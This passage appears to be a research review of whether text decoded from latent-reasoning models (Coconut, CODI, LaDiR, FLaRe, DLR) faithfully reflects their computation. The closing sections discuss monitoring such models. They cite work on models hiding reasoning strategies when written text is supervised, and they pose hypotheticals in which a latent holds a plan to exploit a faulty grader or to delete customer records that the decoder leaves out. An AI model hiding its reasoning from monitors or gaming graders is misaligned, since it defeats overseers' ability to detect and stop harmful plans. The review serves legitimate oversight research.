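Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for solutions without knowing the reference solution. To verify a candidate step, they changed a number in the question and checked that the value in the latent changed as the step predicted. For a Coconut model based on GPT-2, they could verify a whole chain for 93% of correct answers when they required at least one of three such changes to have the predicted effect, and for 67% when they required all three to.

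This is an intervention on the question. It shows that the latents track the question's numbers, but the answer could also track them by a separate route. Dilgren and Wiegreffe call the evidence from the reference solutions correlational and don't claim that the model uses the chains they found.

When they cut the latent reasoning short on logic puzzles, or removed it entirely, the models' answers hardly changed, whereas models that reason in writing needed 47% to 98% of their reasoning. They also trained single models that could answer with or without latents. On the puzzles, Coconut did equally well both ways, and CODI's scores differed by at most 0.4 points. The advantage of latent reasoning on these puzzles apparently came from the training rather than the extra computation.

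*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) reports a similar result on ProsQA, one of the same datasets. In a typical ProsQA puzzle, every dax is a wug, every wug is a blicket and Rex is a dax, and the model must decide whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. Removing the latents from four fine-tuned Coconut models lowered accuracy by at most one point.

When the researchers read the latents, the final answer dominated from the start, with no sign of the steps leading to it. They think the model finds the answer in a single pass over the question and then copies it through the latents. If so, the latents would show the right answer even though the model didn't need them to find it.

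Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on a simplified ProsQA, and these models did depend on their latents. Without the latents, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8% in a two-layer model and from 95.2% to 53.0% in an eight-layer one.

### Patterns that also appear in the controls

A readable pattern is weak evidence for a mechanism if models without the mechanism show it too. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* with a control model that was trained on Coconut's curriculum but used fixed, learned tokens in place of the states that Coconut feeds back. On arithmetic, intermediate results were readable more often in the control than in CODI. On a graph path-finding task, the control also reproduced the pattern that Coconut's developers had taken as a sign of parallel search.

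Aswal and colleagues then removed the latents:

| System | Arithmetic, with latents | Arithmetic, without | Graph task, with latents | Graph task, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7% | 7.7% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| CODI | 41.8% | 25.6% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Control with fixed tokens | 26.4% | 21.4% | 95.4% | 95.6% |

As in the other studies, the latents matter for arithmetic and hardly at all for logic. Removing them is an imprecise test, both because it gives the model unfamiliar input and because a model that copes without its latents may still have used them when they were there. On the graph task, deleting the few latent directions to which the model's loss was most sensitive did not change Coconut's answers, but amplifying them changed some. Aswal and colleagues conclude that a latent's influence is a matter of degree, and that we should treat latents as "hidden computation, not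 hidden explanation".

Removing latents and swapping them can also give very different impressions of how much the answer depends on them. Coconut lost most of its arithmetic accuracy without its latents, yet in the twin test it followed a swapped latent on only 7.3% of pairs. The two experiments used different base models, so this comparison is tentative. But one model could produce both results if it needs something in the latent positions but takes the particular numbers from the question.

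Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, set each of the six latent vectors to zero, one at a time. In several models, this changed 10% to 20% or more of the answers on GSM8K, but mostly under 10% on CommonsenseQA. They also found that a change in written reasoning mainly affected the next step, while in latent reasoning the effect often skipped steps, sometimes going straight from an early vector to the last. So even if every vector decoded to a sensible step, reading them in order could give the wrong idea of which step depends on which.

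### Two meanings of "faithful"

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reaches a much more optimistic conclusion about the same two systems, calling their latents "faithful, compressed encodings" of the reasoning process. As evidence, it shows that the latents are arranged much like the internal states of a model that reasons in writing, and that a linear map can predict one from the other.

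The results of their own interventions fit this description poorly. When they moved all the latents from one problem into another, only 2.5% of the answers changed, compared with 95.0% when they did the same with written reasoning. Removing all the latents changed 10.7% of the answers.

Chang and colleagues nonetheless regard the transplant as a success, because it scored 48.3% on a measure of whether the answer shifted towards the other problem's answer. They don't define the measure precisely. If it is the share of cases that moved in that direction, 48.3% is about what we would expect by chance.

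Small edits designed to push a latent towards a particular answer worked better, changing 21.5% to 24.1% of answers. So the vectors can influence the output, but people can steer a model with a vector without knowing what the vector means.

Some of the disagreement is about what "faithful" means. Chang and colleagues call a latent faithful if it encodes the steps that a written solution would contain, whereas the twin test measures whether the answer depends on those steps. A latent could encode every step without the answer depending on them, and something close to that seems to happen on the logic puzzles.

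### A judge's score is not an intervention

*Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces SELR, in which a single network generates the latents, answers from them and learns to turn them back into written reasoning. It decodes the latents without access to the question or the image. An earlier system, Heima, needed separate decoders.

Zhao and colleagues assessed faithfulness by having GPT-4o score, from 0 to 1, how well the decoded reasoning agreed with the model's answer. The score averaged about 0.5 when the answer was right and about 0.26 when it was wrong. They take the difference as a sign that the text reflects genuine reasoning.

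But agreement would also be higher for correct answers if the answer didn't depend on the latents at all. Suppose the decoded text supports the right answer on 60% of questions, whatever answer the model gives. When the model is right, the text and the answer agree 60% of the time. When it is wrong, they agree only if the text supports the same wrong answer. That can't happen more than 40% of the time, and it usually happens far less because there are many possible wrong answers.

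Zhao and colleagues also compared SELR with Heima on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, where SELR scored 0.21 and Heima 0.17. They attribute the lead to the shared network, which they say inherently aligns the explanation with the computation. That claim seems too strong, because SELR answers and decodes in separate passes with different prompts, and its training rewards a correct answer and a correct explanation but not agreement between them. The network could learn to produce the answer and the explanation from different parts of the latent.

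A low score is more useful than a high one. If a text clearly argues for one answer and the model gives another, we can tell without an intervention that the text isn't a full account of how the model reached its answer.

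## What can the decoder miss or invent?

A decoded text can end with the same number as the model's answer and still leave out something the answer depends on. The decoder may turn two different latents into the same sentence, and it may add details that neither latent contains. Further training can also change the latents after the decoder's training has ended, so it may decode them incorrectly.

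### Two latents, one text

Suppose one number in a latent determines whether a step adds or subtracts. The decoder writes a plus sign when the number is above zero and a minus sign when it is below, so 0.1 and 2 both give "18 + 3 = 21". But the answer reader receives the number itself and can treat the two values differently. If values near zero often went with mistakes during training, the answer reader may learn to rely more on the question when it receives such a value. The decoded text is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show that the model was uncertain or that the answer reader relied more on the question.

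The people who build these systems want decoders to be tolerant in this way. FLaRe's training gives each chain a region of latent space, and the Cosmos decoder recovers a text even from a very noisy latent. Ouali and colleagues acknowledge a drawback. The difference between direct and decoded accuracy measures a mismatch that, in their words, "the decoder hides".

Their sampling experiment shows that the decoder and the answer reader respond to different things. They generated 16 latents for each GSM8K question, then decoded each latent into text and also ran the answer reader on it. After the second stage of training, the decoded texts contained an average of 2.89 different answers per question, while the answer reader produced 1.93. So for each question there was, on average, about one decoded answer that the reader never produced. The decoder picked up differences between latents that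 didn't change the reader's answer. The experiment doesn't test for omission, where the decoder misses differences that the reader picks up, but it would be surprising if the mismatch ran in only one direction.

LaDiR's encoder reads one sentence at a time, and FLaRe's reads only the chain of equations. Apart from random noise, the latents they produce can contain only what follows from that text. Any extra information must come from the network that generates new latents, because it also receives the question. In the second stage of training, the answer loss changes how this network generates latents, so extra information could start to help at that stage.

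A decoder can also drop an ordinary detail. In *SentenceMIM*, Livne, Swersky and Fleet (2020) trained an earlier text autoencoder whose encoder, like a VAE's, outputs a mean and a variance. They encoded a sentence about a company that didn't break out its fourth-quarter results. When they decoded the mean, "fourth-quarter" was missing, but when they decoded a random sample from the same distribution, the phrase was there. The shorter sentence was fluent, so a reader would have no reason to suspect an omission. This is one example from a small model, and the decoder may have produced "fourth-quarter" the second time only because it is a common phrase. The example is still relevant because FLaRe and PLANNER train their diffusion models on the encoder's means.

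Some omissions would be much larger. FLaRe's decoder learned to write solutions to mathematics problems, so it would probably still write one if a latent held something else, such as a plan to exploit a faulty grading program.

### Room for about 2,000 bits

A rough estimate of how much a latent could hold beyond its text starts with the number of bits the text needs. Half of the chains in FLaRe's main training set have 21 tokens or fewer. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each token takes about 17 bits to specify, and a 21-token text takes at most 357. Real chains need far fewer bits because they consist almost entirely of numbers and arithmetic signs.

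FLaRe's latent has 8 × 512 = 4,096 numbers. For half of the training examples, the decoder receives each number multiplied by 0.7, with noise added. If the numbers have a variance of 1, the signal then makes up 0.49 of the total variance and the noise 0.51. Shannon's formula for the information that can pass through Gaussian noise gives

½ · log₂(1 + 0.49 / 0.51) ≈ 0.49 bits per number

For 4,096 numbers, this comes to about 2,000 bits, more than five times what the text needs.

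FLaRe also applies dropout to the latent, with a probability of 0.4. If this removes individual numbers at random, about 1,200 bits of capacity remain. Capacity also depends on how widely the encoder spreads its latents. With a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, it would fall to about 640 bits even before dropout. But the KL penalty is so weak that the encoder could also spread them more widely, which would increase capacity.

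All this shows the latent's capacity, but the model may use only part of it. To get near Shannon's limit, a system has to pack information very efficiently, and nothing in FLaRe's training encourages that. An encoder can also use the spare capacity to store the same fact in many numbers, so that the fact survives when noise ruins some of them. A latent full of such repetition would hold little more information than its text.

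### Ethan, Sarah and two million lemons

The clearest examples of invented details come from a system that doesn't use diffusion. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced this system, Discrete Latent Reasoning (DLR). It draws each written solution as an image, compresses the image into a few vectors and replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a list of 10,000. A language model learns to generate these entries as if they were words and then write the answer. A separate decoder can turn the entries back into text without seeing the question.

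DLR's latents hold too little information, which is the opposite of FLaRe's problem. With Qwen3-4B as the base model, DLR uses about 6.5 entries for a GSM8K problem. Choosing one of 10,000 entries takes 13.3 bits, so the whole latent holds at most about 86 bits. The same base model uses about 120 tokens when trained to write out its reasoning. The latent has less than one bit for each of those tokens, so the decoder has to supply much of the wording itself.

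The decoder often fills in details incorrectly. In one problem, Eliza earns $400 for her regular hours and $60 for overtime. The decoded text has both amounts, but it calls her Ethan and mentions "extra comic pays". Elsewhere, metres become miles, and Tom's name changes to Sarah halfway through. The decoded text for a problem about two people sharing nine pizzas ends with "45 people at the party", but 45 is the number of slices each person gets.

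Chang and colleagues call such errors inconsequential because the arithmetic and answers are right. That judgment is fair for word problems, but it would not be for a model that works with files or money, where it may matter most which file or whose money is involved. A decoder that swaps nouns could render the model's plan to delete a customer's records as a plan to delete a test file.

The decoded arithmetic can also be wrong. In one problem, the task is to find when a lemon tree will start to make money if it costs $90 to plant and grows 2,256,855 lemons a year, which sell for $1.50 each. The decoded text multiplies 90 by $1.50 to get $135, multiplies that by 12 and stops. DLR still gives the correct answer, 1 year, which the decoded text doesn't explain. Chang and colleagues attribute the strange numbers to noise in the reconstruction and the correct answer to the latent. But a tree that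 grows more than two million lemons a year clearly pays for itself in the first year, so the model may have answered from the question alone.

DLR's latents affect its answers. With Qwen3-VL-4B, truncating the latents after four entries lowered average accuracy on four arithmetic benchmarks by 12.4 points, from 63.2%. This doesn't show that the answers follow the steps in the decoded text, because nobody tested whether changing a step changes the answer.

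LaDiR's latents have far more capacity than DLR's, and its finished texts look better. In one published example, where Billy sells DVDs to eight customers on Tuesday, the decoder turns four blocks into four correct sentences that keep Billy, the DVDs and Tuesday.

Partway through the iPhone problem, however, the same decoder produced "Alice" and "Instagram". Kang and colleagues describe these as noisy parts that the model learns to ignore. But if the decoder added these words only to fill gaps, the latent contained nothing for the model to ignore.

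FLaRe's language route also takes the question as input, and it is harder to check because it has to assign a meaning to each number. In the problem about Lucy's orange trees, the latent may hold only 4*2=8 and 80/8=10. The decoder can infer from the question that 8 is the number of dollars per tree. Its explanation is then partly its own solution to the problem, and it will make sense whether or not the answer reader used the 8 in that way.

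In the twin test, Ouali and colleagues decoded latents only by the symbolic route, so we can't judge from their results how far to trust the sentences produced by the language route. A similar test could give the language route a latent for Ann aged 8 and a question in which she is 9. If the output gave her age as 9, that age would have come from the question instead of the latent.

### What keeps the latents readable

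A decoder can read only latents that resemble the ones it trained on. The table shows which parts of each system's training hold the latents near readable text, and which could pull them away:

| System | Keeps latents readable | Could pull them away |
|---|---|---|
| LaDiR, second stage | Flow-matching loss, with a weight of 5 | Answer loss, with a weight of 1 |
| FLaRe, second stage | Flow-matching loss towards re-encoded texts and earlier examples, with a weight of 5 | Answer loss, with a weight of 1 |
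| LaDi-RL | No term in the reinforcement learning objective | Reward for programs that pass their tests |
| Uni-LaDiR | No reconstruction loss | Losses on later steps and the final output |
| DLR, reinforcement learning | Reward for useful decoded text, with a weight of 0.25, and a small penalty for departing from the earlier model | Reward for correct answers |

A weight of 5 may sound safe, but it limits drift without preventing it. Suppose that moving a latent a distance d from the encoder's version lowers the answer loss by g · d. With a weight of λ on the flow-matching loss, the total changes by

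λ · d² − g · d

This is lowest at d = g / (2λ). With g = 1 and λ = 5, the latent settles at a distance of 0.1. If λ falls to 0.5, the distance grows to 1. A real latent can move in thousands of directions and the losses are more complicated, but the latent still moves until the two pulls cancel out.

Early drift would be hard to notice when the decoder writes the same text for every latent in a region. The latent could move a long way within its region, in directions that help the answer reader, without changing the text. Once the latent left the region, the decoder would probably write a different fluent solution before it wrote anything garbled.

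Retraining the decoder wouldn't easily fix this. It normally learns from pairs of texts and latents that the encoder supplies, but nobody knows the correct text for a latent that has drifted.

FLaRe shows no sign of such drift so far, but its second stage is short. When Ouali and colleagues removed either of the two parts of its flow-matching loss, decoded accuracy fell by one point or less. They didn't report a run without both, which would have shown how quickly the latents become unreadable when training depends only on the answer.

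DLR instead rewards the decoded text. During reinforcement learning, its decoder turns each latent into text. A second language model then receives the question and that text, and the reward depends on whether it answers correctly. Removing this reward lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 63.3% to 59.6%, so in this case rewarding readable latents also helped accuracy.

However, the reward only weakly guarantees readability. The second model also sees the question, so it may solve the problem even if the text is useless. Even a good text is rewarded for leading the second model to the right answer, whether or not DLR's own answer depends on the same steps.

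### Encoding the text again

Normally, nothing checks what a latent contains before the model answers from it. *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* (2026) calls this "open-loop latent conditioning". Because the model also receives the question, its output can look plausible even when the latent has lost part of the problem, and the loss may become apparent only through a later mistake.

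A simple test could reveal whether the answer uses something that the text leaves out:

1. Generate a latent for a question and record the model's answer.
2. Decode the latent into text, without showing the decoder the question.
3. Encode that text to get a new latent.
4. Have the model answer the same question from the new latent.

The new latent contains only what the encoder can get from the text. Suppose the correct answer is 21, as in the problem about Ann's brother. These are some of the possible results:

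| First answer | Last number in the text | Answer from the new latent | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 21 | 21 | No sign of an omission |
| 21 | 24 | 24 | The first latent affected the answer in a way that the text doesn't show |
| 24 | 21 | 21 | The first latent was unclear, and re-encoding cleaned it up |
| 21 | 24 | 21 | The answer comes from the question |

The second row is the one to look for. It could mean that the first latent held a correct step that the decoder got wrong. It could also mean that the first latent looked unreliable, so the reader relied on the question instead, which it didn't do with the clean new latent. The text would be missing something in both cases, but only in the first would it be missing reasoning.

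Any change to a latent may change the answer, so the test needs a control in which researchers move the first latent by the same distance in random directions. If the answers change just as often, the test gives no specific evidence about the text. Researchers should also focus on questions that the model can't answer without a latent. If it can get the answer from the question alone, changing the latent will rarely change the answer.

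Twin latents would make the test even stronger. The model could receive the original question with the twin's latent, and then with a copy made by decoding that latent to text and re-encoding the text. If the answer followed the twin's latent more often than it followed the copy, the text would have lost something that matters to the answer.

FLaRe already has every part this test needs, because its second stage re-encodes decoded chains. But Ouali and colleagues use the new latents only as training targets and don't report whether the answer changes when the model takes them as input. The round-trip comparisons for Cosmos and Meta's LCM measured the distance between latents, which doesn't show whether the difference affects an answer.

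Re-encoding could also become part of the model. If the answer reader received only latents re-encoded from the decoded text, it couldn't use content that the decoder had left out, though it could still answer from the question alone.

With twenty denoising steps, decoding the latent as well raises FLaRe's time per question to 959 milliseconds, more than three times that of a written chain of thought. Decoding it after the model has answered would avoid the delay, but the text would then once again describe the reasoning instead of being a step in it.

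### Reading latents to oversee a model

Kang and colleagues present readability as one of LaDiR's main advantages. They argue that earlier latent reasoning methods lack interpretability, whereas the VAE makes each step explicit and therefore "more transparent". They also say that each block's text represents that whole latent thought, since the decoder handles every block separately.

The comparison with earlier methods is reasonable, since LaDiR's decoder writes full sentences rather than just lists of likely tokens. The evidence doesn't establish the stronger claim that the sentence represents the whole thought. That claim rests on a few examples that decode well, and they don't show what the sentence leaves out of a block. LaDiR also skips the decoder in ordinary use, so someone would have to choose to run it.

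Many safety researchers value written reasoning as a way to oversee AI systems. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call it a "new and fragile opportunity", because people or other models can check the reasoning for signs of bad intentions. They warn that a model that reasons in a continuous latent space may not need to put any of its thoughts into words, which would remove this opportunity. Chang and colleagues cite that paper when they list opacity among the main weaknesses of continuous latent reasoning.

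A decoder recovers some of what is lost, but whether it recovers enough depends on what people use the text for. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) studies models that reason by repeatedly passing their internal states through the same layers. It treats text decoded from those states as an "instrumented readout" rather than the mechanism that produces the answer. It seems right to treat text decoded from LaDiR and FLaRe the same way.

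One advantage of latent diffusion over looped models is that claims about its latents are much easier to check. A FLaRe latent is a separate object that researchers can save, edit, swap or re-encode, as the twin test shows. The paper on looped models says that its researchers couldn't manipulate the latent reasoning, so they only observed how predictions changed from one loop to the next.

Written reasoning isn't a perfect standard either. The same paper cites a growing body of research in which language models seem to settle on an answer before writing a chain of thought to justify it. Li and colleagues cite work by Skaf and others (2025) in which models learned to hide their reasoning strategies when training supervised the written text. DLR's reward puts similar pressure on decoded text, so it might teach a model to produce latents that decode into text that reads well while the actual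 reasoning happens elsewhere.

A model could deliberately leave some of its reasoning out of the decoded text, but the experiments on LaDiR, FLaRe and DLR weren't designed to detect this. They measure accuracy and readability on mathematics, puzzles and code, where the model has nothing to gain by hiding its reasoning. Omissions in these systems are much more likely to be side effects of compression and training than deliberate deception, but a person relying on the text would miss the same information in either case.

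Missed and invented details cause different problems for someone monitoring a model. Suppose a monitor reads the decoded text from 10,000 tasks, and in ten of them the model has a plan that somebody should stop. If the text reveals nine of the plans, the monitor misses one. If the decoder also invents something equally alarming in 1% of the other tasks, the monitor raises about 100 false alarms along with the nine real ones, and people may start to dismiss the real ones.

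These rates are made up, and we can't infer the real ones from results on arithmetic. In the twin test, FLaRe's decoded text seldom left out a change that affected the answer, but the decoder had trained on hundreds of thousands of similar chains. A harmful plan would be rare and probably unlike anything in its training data, and that is when a decoder is most likely to write something familiar instead.

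The systems are also small, and Kang and colleagues describe LaDiR's scope as mainly mathematics and puzzles. A general-purpose model that reasoned this way would need a decoder that could put almost any thought into words, including kinds of thought for which it had no written examples to learn from.
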